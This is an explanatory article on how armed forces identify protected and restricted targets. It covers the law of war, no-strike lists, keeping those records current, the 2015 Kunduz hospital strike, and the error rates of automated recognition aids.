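# Restricted-target identification in military targeting: what automated aids do, what people must decide, and how errors get through

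## What may not be attacked, and what counts as an accidental attack

Restricted-target identification is the part of military targeting in which staff work out whether a proposed target, or anything an attack on it would damage, is protected from attack or subject to special limits. Armed forces keep records of such places, people and objects, and increasingly use software to check proposed targets against those records and sensor data.

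Suppose a headquarters approves a building for attack as an enemy barracks, but the soldiers have left and the building is now a clinic. The staff don't intend to attack a clinic, the coordinates are correct, and the target has passed every required approval. If no one notices the change, the strike will hit patients. Whether the attackers have broken the law depends on what they knew and what they could have found out in time.

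### The legal rules

The law of war is also called the law of armed conflict or international humanitarian law. Its main treaty text on attacks is the *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (1977), known as Additional Protocol I. The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it, though it accepts many of its rules as customary law, which binds states through their general practice.

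The rule of distinction requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Under Article 52, an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and its destruction, capture or neutralisation offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A building can therefore be a military objective in March and a civilian object in June, even if the building itself has not changed. People can change status too. Article 41 protects a soldier who is surrendering, already a prisoner, or incapacitated by wounds, as long as that soldier commits no hostile act and does not try to escape.

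Proportionality concerns civilians who are not the target of an attack but will be harmed by it. Attackers must not attack if they expect civilian loss that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. Because the rule compares expectations, a strike that kills many civilians may have been lawful if the planners had good reason to expect few deaths. A strike may also have been unlawful even if, by luck, it hurt nobody.

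The rules on precautions, in Article 57, matter most for the clinic. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the objective is not civilian and has no special protection. They must also choose weapons and methods that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm, and give effective warning of attacks that may affect civilians unless circumstances do not permit it. Even after approval, forces must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the objective is not a military one, that it has special protection, or that the civilian harm would be excessive. The treaty does not limit this last duty to planners and decision-makers, so it also applies to the crew on its way to the target.

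How thoroughly an attacker must check a target depends on what is "feasible". When Algeria joined the treaty, it declared that the word refers to what is feasible given the circumstances and "the information and means available at the time", according to the text in the public treaty database of WIPO, a United Nations agency. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) defines it as what is practicable or practically possible, using all the information reasonably available. Neither text mentions software when explaining the word. Still, if feasibility depends on the means available, a headquarters that can compare a target with last week's imagery in a few minutes has a heavier duty to do so than one that would need days.

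When verification leaves doubt, Additional Protocol I requires attackers to treat a person of doubtful status as a civilian, and to presume that an object normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as a house, a school or a place of worship, is not contributing to military action. NATO's doctrine repeats the presumption for objects. The United States entered a reservation to that passage, arguing that customary law contains no such presumption and that one might demand a degree of certainty which combat does not allow. The Pentagon moved some way towards the presumption in July 2023, when it revised its Law of War Manual to require commanders to presume protection unless the information available indicates a military objective.

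The presumption of civilian use gives the clinic limited protection. It covers objects *normally dedicated* to civilian purposes, and the targeting staff believe they are looking at a barracks, so it doesn't help until someone has a reason to doubt the label.

### How protection ends

Civilians lose their protection from attack for as long as they take a direct part in hostilities. An ordinary civilian object loses it when its use turns it into a military objective, as when a force stores ammunition in a warehouse. Under Article 13, a medical unit loses protection only if someone uses it, outside its humanitarian function, to commit acts harmful to the enemy. Even then, the attacker must first give a warning, with a reasonable time limit where appropriate, and the other side must have ignored it. Having wounded soldiers in the wards, guards at the door, or staff who carry light weapons for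 their own defence does not count as a harmful act.

NATO and the United States disagree about places with both a protected and a military use. NATO requires that the protected function has ceased before such a place can become a target. An empty hospital that serves as a command post may become a target, but if it still treats patients, it keeps its protected status and staff class it as dual-use. The United States rejects this in its reservation: objects "are either military objectives or they are not", and under NATO's wording an enemy could shield a headquarters indefinitely by leaving a few wards open. Germany made a similar objection, holding that a dual-use facility is by definition a military objective.

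The American argument is persuasive for a bridge or a power station, but it settles less about hospitals than it appears to. The 1949 Geneva Conventions, which bind the United States, themselves require a warning, and the expected harm to civilian patients must still pass the proportionality test. Two allies with the same intelligence about the same hospital may therefore reach different conclusions. Software that reports only "hospital: protected" would not give either ally enough information to decide.

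### The no-strike list and the restricted target list

Armed forces turn these rules into working records, including two lists whose names outsiders easily confuse. A no-strike list contains things that forces may not attack, while a restricted target list contains things they may attack within limits.

The US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the American manual on joint targeting, describes the no-strike list as a list of objects or entities protected by international law, the rules of engagement, or both. (Rules of engagement are a force's own orders on when and how it may use force.) The manual says this list "is not a target list". A restricted target, by contrast, is a valid target on which a commander has placed specific restrictions for operational reasons. The commander might require consultation with a particular national agency first, or ban cluster munitions.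 One of the manual's examples is a set of mobile phone towers that the enemy uses and friendly forces also need. Anyone who wants to exceed the restriction must go back to the headquarters that set it.

NATO uses nearly the same definitions, with some differences that matter to anyone who writes software to read the lists:

- NATO places entities on the no-strike list under international law or for "policy reasons", where the American text refers to law and rules of engagement.
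- In NATO the restricted target list is a subset of the joint target list, the main list of validated targets. The American manual reserves the joint target list for targets with no restrictions and keeps restricted ones on a separate list.
- NATO requires each restriction to state precisely how it limits an attack, how long it lasts and who may lift it. The American manual asks that staff document restrictions clearly in the target's folder.

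An entry on a no-strike list (NSL) therefore does not prove that an attack would be a crime. In a reservation to an earlier edition of NATO's *AJP-3.9* (2016), Germany insisted that, since policy may be the only reason for an entry, "not all attacks on NSL entities will constitute a violation of law". The American manual also allows for this, noting that some attacks on listed entities would damage relations with other governments or populations. Absence from the list does not make an attack lawful either, since the clinic in the converted barracks has full legal protection from the day it opens, even if nobody has entered it in a database.

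"Restricted-target identification" is broader than the doctrinal term "restricted target". It covers the search for protected objects as well as for lawful targets subject to restrictions.

### From target development to strike

Both doctrines describe targeting as a cycle of six phases, with slightly different names. In outline:

| Phase | What the staff do | Where protected status comes up |
|---|---|---|
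| 1. Objectives and guidance | The commander sets aims and limits, and decides who may approve targets | In NATO, staff receive early guidance on what belongs on the no-strike list |
| 2. Target development | Analysts identify and describe possible targets; a board validates them | Analysts establish what the object is and does; the board checks that an attack would comply with the law |
| 3. Capabilities analysis | Planners compare ways of acting against the target | Trained analysts estimate collateral damage |
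| 4. Commander's decision | The commander approves a prioritised list and assigns forces | The commander weighs expected civilian harm against the advantage |
| 5. Mission planning and execution | Units plan and carry out the action | Crews and controllers watch for changes and cancel or suspend if necessary |
| 6. Assessment | Staff judge the results | Staff assess the actual collateral damage; NATO also tracks civilian casualties |

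Most identification happens during target development. Analysts open an electronic folder on a possible target, add intelligence until the folder meets a set standard, and then add the target to a candidate list. A validation board decides whether the target complies with the commander's guidance, the law and the rules of engagement. If it does, the board moves it to a list of approved targets.

Between those two steps, the Joint Chiefs of Staff provide for vetting, in which intelligence agencies outside the command review what the target is. Vetting is optional, and the manual reserves it for targets that the commander considers at high risk of mischaracterisation or of dual use, because vetting every target would overwhelm the agencies. However, if the staff are confident but wrong that a building is a barracks, it will not seem high-risk, and their confidence may keep outside reviewers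 from seeing the error.

The collateral damage estimate in phase 3 may not catch the mistake either. NATO uses the American method, in which certified analysts consider, among other things, how close the target is to non-military entities. The method approximates harm around the target and assumes that the target itself is what the folder describes.

The timing of checks also matters. In deliberate targeting, staff work through the phases in advance against known targets, so their checks can be thorough but can also be weeks old when the weapon arrives. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that appear or are found during the current period of operations, usually the current 24 hours. Crews and controllers find, fix and track the target, clear the remaining restrictions, engage and assess. If the target was unexpected, they must also complete development and validation as they go. Checks in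 dynamic targeting are recent, but there is less time to do them.

Allies have not fully agreed on whether someone must look again at that point. NATO defines positive identification as reasonable certainty that an entity is a valid military objective, and divides it into function and location. Italy recorded a reservation to NATO's 2016 edition, stating that the requirement for crews to always obtain positive identification during phase 5 applies only to dynamic targeting. On that view, the identification of a planned target may rest on earlier work. An error like the clinic, in which the location is right but the function is wrong, can then go undetected.

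### Software that advises and weapons that select

People can use a targeting aid in almost any phase of this sequence. The rules that apply to it depend on whether it only informs people or also controls part of a weapon.

Decision-support software provides information to a person, who then decides. It may compare a target folder with a no-strike list, flag a red cross on a roof in a satellite image, rank candidate targets or propose new ones. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, explicitly excludes systems that are not weapon systems, so most such software falls outside it.

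The directive does cover semi-autonomous weapons, which, once activated, are meant to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. Such a weapon may perform many functions by itself, including tracking and identifying targets, choosing when to fire and steering to impact. A homing missile that nobody guides after launch still counts as semi-autonomous, provided that crews use it in a way that makes the chosen target, as far as possible, the only one its sensor will find. A "specific target group" means something like one particular formation of tanks, not every tank of a given model.

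Autonomous weapons, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. They include weapons that a person supervises and can stop. Such weapons have existed for decades. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul, They Need an Update*, published in July 2026, cites the Israeli Harpy drone, which could find and attack radar emitters from the early 1990s onward.

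The barracks error would arise differently in each class. Decision-support software might propose the building, or fail to flag the clinic, and a person would approve the strike. With a semi-autonomous weapon, a person would pick the building and the weapon would fly accurately to it. An autonomous weapon would match the building, or the people around it, to a target description, and no one would check that match beforehand.

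Real systems do not always fit the distinction between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. According to a Just Security article, the American company Anduril's Altius drone can carry out a whole mission by itself, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must still make the final decision to engage. Its users therefore run it as a semi-autonomous weapon, although it is capable of autonomy. In another of the article's examples, a commander sends a drone swarm against a particular tank formation seen 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. If the drones then search the area for single tanks that presumably belonged to the formation, it is unclear whether a person has still selected what they hit. This matters for protected objects because the wider the search, the more things that are not tanks will pass in front of the sensors.

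There is a deeper disagreement about whether software further up the chain counts as a weapon system. In *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that programs which fuse sensor data, choose targets and assign weapons should count as weapon systems in their own right, because the decision that matters is made there rather than in the drone. They want the Pentagon to write this into the revision of Directive 3000.09 that the White House ordered in June 2026. Their proposed definition would cover software that can select and engage targets without a person, but not software that proposes a hundred targets for an officer to approve one by one, even if the officer spends only seconds on each. The directive's own test also depends on who selects the target and doesn't address how carefully they do it, though much of what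 can go wrong with a clinic happens when a person approves a target without checking it carefully.

### Accidental attacks

The Department of Defense defines an unintended engagement as the use of force against people or things that the commander or operator "did not intend to be the targets" of an American operation. This includes collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow.

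Under this definition, civilian deaths that the commander foresaw and accepted within those limits are not unintended engagements, however many there are, so a fall in unintended engagements need not mean an equal fall in civilian deaths. The directive also does not set a goal of zero unintended engagements. In the directive, minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still achieving the mission, so a force that avoided every error by never firing would not meet the standard.

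The word "intend" is also ambiguous. The crew that bombs the clinic intended to hit that building, but not to hit a clinic. If "intend" refers only to the location, the definition excludes this case. If it also refers to what the crew thought was there, the definition covers it. The second reading makes better sense because the directive lists human error as a cause of failure, alongside malfunctions, jamming and decoys, and mistaking what a building is used for is a common human error.

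Accidental attacks on protected objects come about in three ways, which call for different remedies.

In a **wrong identification**, the staff or the software mistake a protected object for a military one. The clinic is an example if it had already opened when the board validated the barracks, because the folder was then out of date on the day of approval. A camera system that classes an ambulance as an armoured vehicle makes the same kind of mistake, but much faster. Better records or a better look at the object could prevent the mistake before anyone approves the strike.

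**An unexpected protected object nearby.** The target is the barracks described in the folder, and soldiers are asleep inside, but nobody knew that a clinic had opened in the house next door. Checking the target's identity more carefully would not help, because the identification is correct. The staff need to know what else is within reach of the weapon's effects, and the legal question is now one of proportionality rather than distinction.

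**Facts that changed after approval.** The board was right when it met, but the soldiers moved out the next day and the clinic opened a week before the strike. More care in phase 2 could not have found the clinic because it did not exist yet. Only a later check can catch this kind of error, and the result must reach someone with the authority and time to stop the attack. The duty to cancel or suspend an attack exists for this situation.

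The categories can overlap. A family that takes shelter beside a military target an hour before impact is both an unexpected presence and a change after approval. Investigators may struggle to tell an outdated record from a late change if nobody knows when a building's use changed. The date is worth establishing because it shows which check could have caught the problem.

An accidental attack can still be unlawful. In NATO's wording, those who carry out an attack are responsible for the facts available to them and also for those "that they should reasonably have obtained". A staff that bombs the clinic after ignoring a month of images showing ambulances at the door has probably breached the duty to verify, even though no one meant to harm a patient. If the staff had instead checked recent imagery, found nothing unusual and struck two hours after the clinic opened, it may have breached no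 duty.

A deliberate unlawful attack differs from all of these in what the attacker knows. For example, an officer knows that a building is a working clinic, has no reason to think its protection has lapsed, and orders the strike anyway. Under Additional Protocol I, wilfully making civilians the object of an attack is a grave breach, and therefore a war crime, if it causes death or serious injury. The damage may be identical to that of an honest mistake. A correct warning can prevent an accident by supplying a fact the operator lacks, but an officer who orders a deliberate attack already has that fact.

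## Keeping the record of protected places correct

A warning about a clinic usually depends on someone having recorded the clinic, mapped it correctly and updated the entry when the building's use changed. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), an instruction also known as CJCSI 3160.01B, gives a detailed public account of how American forces do this. Later versions exist, including 3160.01D of 2021, so current practice may differ in some details.

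### The American no-strike process

The first step is to identify protected places, a job that many organisations share. Intelligence agencies, the military services and allied forces report these places to the combatant command, the headquarters that runs US operations in a region. Commands also rely on the State Department and aid organisations, though the instruction cannot bind them. Whoever reports a place also characterises it by stating its function, such as hospital, school, mosque or refugee camp. That function becomes a category code, which largely determines whether a database search will find the place. Protected places need coordinates as accurate as those of targets. Commands should also encourage analysts to estimate how long the occupants will stay and to supply an outline of the building, since a single point cannot show how close a blast would come to its walls.

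Category I codes cover the most sensitive places, including medical facilities, schools, embassies, religious sites, refugee camps and dams. Category II codes cover the rest, such as housing, markets, stadiums and power stations. A command starts its no-strike list by searching for a core set of codes, mostly from Category I, and may then add others. An ordinary block of flats may therefore be missing from the list even though it is still protected.

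Staff nominate a place by entering it in the Modernized Integrated Database, the central US intelligence record of such facilities, or by passing the details to a coordinator who can. They give its name, location and outline and, if they know, how many people work there and when. Commands should also expect nominations by fax, phone and email, and in person.

Analysts at the combatant command then verify the nomination. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) supervises the specialist centres that approve each facility's entry, and it looks for database errors: coordinates that mark only the middle of a city, two identification numbers for one building, a name that belongs to a different number, or a wrong category code. Whenever the no-strike list or a target list changes, the command must also check whether any place appears on both. If a place is in danger, the command may list it before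 the checks are finished, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff call "a prudent action".

These checks are good at finding clerical faults. They are much worse at catching the error in the entry for the clinic in the old barracks, because that entry has the right coordinates, a single number and a category code that was correct when an analyst chose it.

The staff consult lawyers, civil affairs officers and allied liaison officers before the combatant commander approves the list. The command then distributes it, mainly through the database. Units without access get it by email, web page or military message, and subordinate commanders must make sure it reaches every level below them. Before any attack, staff must check the target against the latest version, even when the target has appeared at short notice.

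Removing a place from the list requires more authority than adding one. Only the combatant commander or a designated representative may change a listed place's status, unless a higher authority decides otherwise. To make the change, staff add a second record with a "hostile" category code, move the place to a target list and note the date and reason. Forces may skip this paperwork when intelligence confirms that the enemy is using the place for military purposes and the strike cannot wait, or when troops are under fire from that place.

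The reverse change, from military back to civilian, gets less attention. The Joint Chiefs of Staff recommend periodically reviewing a place that has lost its protection. If the place shows no sign of returning to its old function after 12 months, commands should work with the analysts to delete the protected entry and keep only the military one. The analysts should keep reviewing the place after deleting that entry. Otherwise, a school that an enemy force occupied for two years and then gave back would appear in the database only as a military target.

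### How correct entries become wrong

One rule in the instruction appears to guard against old information. Before a strike, commands should make sure that the imagery behind the collateral damage estimate is no more than 90 days old. The force commander may extend this limit to 180 days if intelligence shows no sign of change around the target. The 2015 text is stricter about the extension than the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009), under which it applied without anyone having to grant it.

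The rule covers the images used for the damage estimate but, according to a footnote in the 2015 version, sets no standard for updating database records. An analyst can therefore satisfy it with last month's image of a building while relying on a ten-year-old entry for what the building is. The condition for the extension is also weak, because intelligence will show no sign of change in an area that nobody has looked at for five months.

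The approval step adds to the problem. Once a commander has approved a list, later reviews may cover only additions and deletions, because staff have already verified the original entries. This saves a great deal of work, but it misses any entry that has become incorrect since it was verified.

Suppose a command holds records on 1,000 buildings, some civilian and some military, and 1 percent of them change use each year. If nobody reviews the records for seven years, the chance that a given entry is still right is 0.99^7, or about 0.932, so about 68 of the 1,000 entries would be wrong. The 1 percent rate is only an assumption, and it could be much higher in a city under bombardment, where people move into whatever buildings are still standing.

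If the staff have time for 100 reviews a year, they could check the 100 buildings they think most likely to change every year, or a different 100 each year until they have covered the whole list. The better choice depends on how well they can predict change. The table shows the number of wrong entries just after the seventh yearly review, assuming that every review finds and corrects any error.

| Share of all changes that occur in the chosen tenth | Wrong with no reviews | Wrong if staff review the same tenth every year | Wrong if staff review a different tenth each year |
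|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (no better than chance) | 68 | 61 | 41 |
| 50% | 65 | 34 | 39 |
| 80% | 58 | 14 | 36 |

(The second column falls because, when change is concentrated in a few buildings, the same buildings change repeatedly, and each counts as wrong only once.)

If the staff can't tell which buildings are likely to change, reviewing the "riskiest" tenth every year corrects only about 7 of the 68 errors. This approach works better than rotation once the chosen tenth accounts for somewhat more than 40 percent of all changes. Even then, the remaining errors are in the other 900 entries, and they keep accumulating because nobody reviews those entries again. A command would do better to check the places it has reason to worry about frequently and rotate slowly through everything else.

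A review schedule of this kind does not help if a protected place was never entered in the database. And if a clinic opens in a building listed as a barracks the week after a yearly review, the building could stay listed as a barracks for almost a year.

Which list the staff review also matters. If a school closes but stays on the no-strike list, forces will avoid an empty building and may miss a military opportunity, but this harms no pupils. If a barracks becomes a clinic, the dangerous error is in the target records, and the no-strike list may have no entry to review. An outdated entry in US databases preceded the strike on a school at Minab, in Iran. A command that keeps its no-strike list current but never reviews its target folders will therefore miss the more lethal errors.

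### Coordinates from aid organisations

Aid organisations can tell the warring parties directly where their clinics are, a practice known as humanitarian deconfliction or humanitarian notification. Global Observatory describes it as one way aid groups try to manage the danger of attacks on medical staff and facilities. Such attacks have continued even though the UN Security Council condemned them in resolution 2286.

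The UN Office for the Coordination of Humanitarian Affairs (OCHA) often acts as the go-between. It has run such a system in Syria since 2014. A participating organisation fills in a template for a fixed site or a planned journey and emails it to OCHA, which forwards the information to the parties unchanged and does not try to verify it. OCHA has also run systems in Yemen, Lebanon and Ukraine, but their forms and rules vary, so aid workers and targeting staff cannot use the same routine in every war.

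Forwarding unverified information is quick and keeps the UN out of disputes about what a building is, but it also sends mistyped coordinates straight to the military. After a few such errors, targeting staff have a reason, or an excuse, to distrust the other notifications. Aid workers may never learn whether anyone entered their clinic on a no-strike list. Taking part is voluntary, and some organisations hesitate because a force that wants to hit hospitals would receive a list of them. A command used to receiving notifications may also come to assume that there is no protected site where none has been reported.

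Some proposals would replace the emails with a record that is harder to dispute. Guha and Galliott (2021), in *Interpreting the Signs*, suggest marking protected sites with QR codes and using blockchain, a shared record that users cannot alter unnoticed. Such a record could settle later disputes about who reported a hospital and when. It could not establish that the hospital is still there, because it would preserve mistaken entries along with correct ones. Someone would also have to check the record before a strike.

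### The digital emblem

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is working on a digital emblem. The red cross, red crescent and red crystal on a roof or vehicle signal legal protection to anyone who can see them, but someone breaking into a hospital's computer network doesn't see them. The ICRC's *Modern Warfare; Timeless Emblems* presents the digital emblem as a way to signal the same protection in cyberspace.

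By 2026 the digital emblem project had support and an organisation behind it, but the technical and legal work was unfinished. An expert group had published a feasibility report in 2023, and the 34th International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent had passed a resolution encouraging the work. According to Digital Watch's *Law, Tech, Humanity, and Trust*, the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet, had set up a working group on it. *IHL's lighthouse navigating towards a digital emblem* (D'Cunha and Vignati, January 2026) reported significant progress on standards and a growing list of supporters. A second phase began in Geneva on 9 July 2026. Its aim, according to the title of the Order of Malta's *Global Launch of the Digital Emblem Project, Phase II* (2026), is to move from legal protection to "operational practice".

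Testing and refining the prototype of the digital emblem will take several years, according to Swissinfo, and the law of war will also need to define the emblem, as it does the red cross. States have updated the law for new technology before, in the 1970s, to make medical aircraft identifiable at night. Seydtaghia points out in *ICRC launches a digital emblem* that it is still unclear whether armed forces and hackers will respect the emblem.

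The digital emblem would do little for the clinic in the old barracks, because it protects servers and data from cyber operations rather than buildings from bombs. But it could help with one gap in the no-strike process. The 2015 instruction allows a hospital's computer network to count as a protected entity, but staff may have to record such networks by hand because standard procedures do not yet exist. With a digital emblem, the hospital could mark its own network and remove the mark when it moves, without waiting for an analyst to update a record.

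### Kunduz, 2015

In the early hours of 3 October 2015, an American AC-130U gunship fired on a trauma hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, run by Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), the medical charity also known as Doctors Without Borders. The aircraft fired 211 rounds in about half an hour. U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (2016) reported 30 dead and 37 wounded. MSF later raised the number of dead to 42, according to the *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan*, a memo from CENTCOM, the US military headquarters responsible for the region.

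The hospital's record was correct, and the notification system had worked. Staff had put the hospital on the no-strike list on 28 October 2014, almost a year before the strike. When the Taliban took Kunduz in late September 2015, MSF sent out the coordinates again, partly through OCHA, and at least 35 people in the military received them by email.

But the planners did not consult the list. U.S. Forces-Afghanistan found that the planning procedure did not require them to, and that the approved plan for the operation marked no protected sites, even though it had passed a legal review. No specific plan covered the night of the strike.

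The crew did not have the list either. They took off 69 minutes early to answer an urgent request, without the usual briefing or materials. At 18:47 their headquarters emailed them graphics that included the hospital's location. The email had not arrived when a communications system on the aircraft failed at 21:09. Nobody at headquarters tried another way to send it or asked whether the crew had received it. It reached a crew member's computer on the afternoon of 4 October, a day and a half after the strike.

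The intended target was a different compound about 400 metres away. Afghan forces planned to raid it, and American troops believed the Taliban held it. When the crew entered its coordinates, their sensors pointed at an empty field. They had moved the aircraft to avoid a threat from the ground, which had made their aim less precise. They searched nearby, found a large compound and asked whether it was the target. The American controller on the ground said it was, although neither he nor his commander could see it and both were relying on a description from Afghan forces.

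The crew had a second chance to notice the mistake. From a better position, one of them entered the coordinates again and saw another compound, which was the real target. They asked the controller to describe the target. He said it had an outer wall, several buildings and an arched gate. The hospital fitted that description well enough, so they went back to treating it as the target.

The aircraft's crew watched the hospital for 68 minutes before firing and never compared its position with the no-strike list. Nobody outside the aircraft knew which coordinates the crew was looking at until one minute before the first shot, when the crew sent them to headquarters. Staff there neither plotted nor acknowledged them. MSF began calling American officials at 2:19, eleven minutes into the attack. At 2:33 an officer who had confirmed the location with MSF told his operations centre that the aircraft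 was hitting the hospital, and the coordinates matched the hospital on the centre's map display. The firing stopped about five minutes later.

A list check could therefore have prevented the attack, but only if someone had checked the location where the guns were pointing, which would have identified the hospital. The strike request gave the coordinates of the intended target, and checking those would have found no match. Software designers can easily overlook this difference because the target in the folder is the obvious thing to check.

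Two MSF flags lay on the hospital's roof, but the building displayed no red cross or red crescent. U.S. Forces-Afghanistan thought one of those symbols might have prevented the attack. That is hard to know, because the crew were looking through sensors at night and at least one of them had watched the same building on an earlier mission without realising it was a hospital.

The commander of US forces in Afghanistan concluded that some of those involved had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict. He did not call the strike a war crime, because nobody involved had known that the building was a hospital. The UN mission in Afghanistan had written that the strike "may amount to a war crime".

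Within weeks, the command had changed its planning procedure to include the no-strike list. CENTCOM (2016) also reported that staff had verified the coordinates of MSF and similar facilities, and that aircraft now carried the no-strike database from take-off, so that crews relied less on messages in flight. Carrying the database addresses the problem of the lost email, but it does not make crews compare the list with what they are looking at, and the copy on board can go out of date during the flight.

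*Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) points to several strikes by the Saudi-led coalition in Yemen in which listed hospitals came under attack, as one did in Kunduz. The paper attributes most of the hospital attacks in Yemen to dynamic targeting and suggests that consulting the no-strike list may not suit operations at short notice. If so, making the check fast enough for crews to use would have helped more than adding entries to the list.

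### What software can add

The most obvious contribution of automated aids is speed. Palantir, an American software company, has built a tool that searches the area around a proposed target for hospitals, schools, housing and other places where civilians may be. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, customers choose which data sets it searches, but these always include the no-strike list. At Kunduz, a search within 400 metres of the *correct* target would have found a hospital. The crew would not have known from this result that they were looking at the hospital, but they might have asked whether they were.

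Linking databases is difficult because the same place can appear under several names. One US database listed the MSF trauma centre as "Kondoz Hospital (Kondoz) Spinzar", so a search for MSF's own name for the building could have missed it. Software can match entries by location as well as by name, and can combine the no-strike list, notifications from aid organisations and the folders on possible targets. When two records disagree about the same building, an analyst then knows what to check. But if the coordinates are 100 metres out, the software may link a clinic's entry to the warehouse next door.

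Software can also compare old entries with newer evidence. A public map may show a clinic where the target folder has a barracks, or a recent satellite image may show a new playground. Such evidence isn't proof, since anyone can edit some public maps, and a force that wanted to shield a headquarters could label it a school. When there is a mismatch, staff should stop relying on the old entry until someone has checked it, rather than let the software rewrite it. Even a modest success rate at recognising such changes in images would help staff decide which of the 900 unreviewed buildings to look at first.

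The simplest tool is software that flags every entry that nobody has confirmed within a set period, or whose occupants expected to leave by now. This requires the date when someone last established what the building was for, which the 2015 instruction does not include among the minimum contents of a no-strike list. The list must give each place's country, identification number, status, category, name and coordinates, and the method that produced the coordinates. The underlying database may hold the date, but unless the list also shows it, a crew or an officer looking at the list cannot tell a building that an analyst checked last week from one that nobody has looked at for seven years.

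## Recognising a protected object, and how often the aid is wrong

A correct record of a protected object can prevent an attack only if someone connects it with the place being targeted, and at Kunduz nobody did. A targeting aid can help make that connection by comparing coordinates with a list, recognising an emblem or a type of building in an image, receiving a signal from the protected object, or detecting what people are doing. But the law protects a clinic because people use it as a clinic, and software can only infer use from clues like these.

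### Where the clues come from

Comparing coordinates, as Palantir's search tool does, is the simplest method. Someone has to choose how far around the proposed target to search. A 50-metre radius will miss a hospital whose listed coordinates are off by 100 metres, but in a city a 500-metre radius will produce a match for almost every target, and the staff will learn little from it. The method works at night and through cloud, and it takes almost no time. But its results are only as complete and current as the list, and it can't find an ambulance on the road, which has no fixed coordinates.

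Image recognition can identify an object that nobody has already recorded. Engineers train a computer-vision model on pictures that people have labelled, and the model then marks regions of a new picture and gives each a label and a score. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that in the US military's main targeting platform, models label possible targets in live satellite or drone video, users see a yellow box around each one, and people check the labels. Some models assess every video frame separately, so they can detect an object in one frame and lose it in the next. The journalist Katrina Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that early Maven detections in Somalia flickered on and off for this reason, and that the analysts soon stopped using them. In later work at sea, spray on the lens could interrupt ship tracking.

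A red cross on a roof is strong evidence that a building is protected, if the camera can pick it up. A cross may be too small for the resolution of the image, or on the side of a vehicle that faces away from the camera. A painted cross may not show at all in a thermal image, which records heat rather than colour. Many places with no emblem are also protected.

Recognising a type of building is harder, because a school and a barracks can both consist of long roofs around a yard. Models therefore rely on accessories, which can mislead them. A white paper from the German defence company Hensoldt and the research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (Anneken, Burkart, Jeschke and colleagues, 2025), gives an invented example in which a submarine's periscope picks up a fishing boat. The model's scores for "military"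 and "civilian" are too close to decide between them. A heat map of the parts of the image that influenced the scores shows that a harpoon on the boat pushed the model towards "military". The display warns the operator that the model cannot classify the boat unaided.

That warning is useful when the model is unsure. The clinic in the old barracks is a worse case because the building still looks like a barracks from above. A better model of building types would give "barracks" a higher score, and no warning would appear.

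Comparing two images of the same place comes closer to showing how it is used. *Sensing the Threat* (Pierson, 2026) counts this "change detection" among the proven uses of computer vision. Shelby Pierson is a former director for analysis at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses imagery for the US military. The software could flag ambulances that were not there last month, and an analyst would have to work out what they mean. It will find nothing if the soldiers left and the patients arrived without changing anything visible from above.

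Some protected objects can identify themselves by sending a cooperative signal. An annex to Additional Protocol I already lets medical aircraft do this with a flashing blue light, a radio message or a radar code, and the digital emblem would do something similar for computer networks. A clinic that controls its own signal can switch it on the day it opens, sooner than any list or satellite could identify it. But the absence of a signal doesn't show that a site is unprotected. Most homes and many clinics will never have a transmitter, power fails in wartime, and some medical staff will prefer not to announce where they are. A signal also proves, at most, who sent it. An army could issue aid organisations with credentials that are hard to forge, but a valid credential would not show that there are still patients in the building. Some combatants will also misuse protective signs even though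 the law forbids it, so a signal is better treated as a strong reason to check than as proof.

When protection begins during an operation, behaviour is often the only clue. No list can include a soldier who is surrendering now or a family that has just run into a cellar. An aid needs continuous video to detect either, and it has to interpret the footage. A man with raised arms may be surrendering or waving to a friend. A soldier too badly wounded to fight can look like one lying down to shoot. Article 41 also requires that the person commits no hostile act and doesn't try to escape, which a single frame can't establish. Counting people as they enter a building is easier than judging their intentions, but the count omits anyone who was inside before filming began.

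The way the software marks a detection can affect what people notice. Manson described a choice in Somalia between drawing a box around a person and covering the person with a blob, which could hide a weapon on the shoulder; a blob could also hide a white flag.

### Misses, false alarms and the threshold

An aid can miss a protected object, or it can raise a false alarm by flagging something that is not protected. Most aids compute a score for each target and flag the target when its score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more protected objects but produces more false alarms, and raising it does the reverse. Reducing both kinds of error at once requires better evidence or a better model.

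Suppose a headquarters runs 1,000 proposed targets through an aid, and 20 of them are in fact protected. The aid catches 90 percent of protected objects and wrongly flags 5 percent of everything else. It will catch 18 of the 20 and miss 2. Of the 980 targets that are not protected, it will flag 49. The staff therefore receive 67 flags, of which 18 are right:

18 / (18 + 49) ≈ 27 percent

About three in four flags are false, even though the aid catches nine protected objects in ten, because so few targets are protected. The aid wrongly flags 5 percent of the 980 unprotected targets, or 49, and correctly flags 90 percent of the 20 protected ones, or 18. A flag still raises the chance that a target is protected from 2 percent to 27 percent, and the absence of a flag lowers it to about 0.2 percent (2 in 933).

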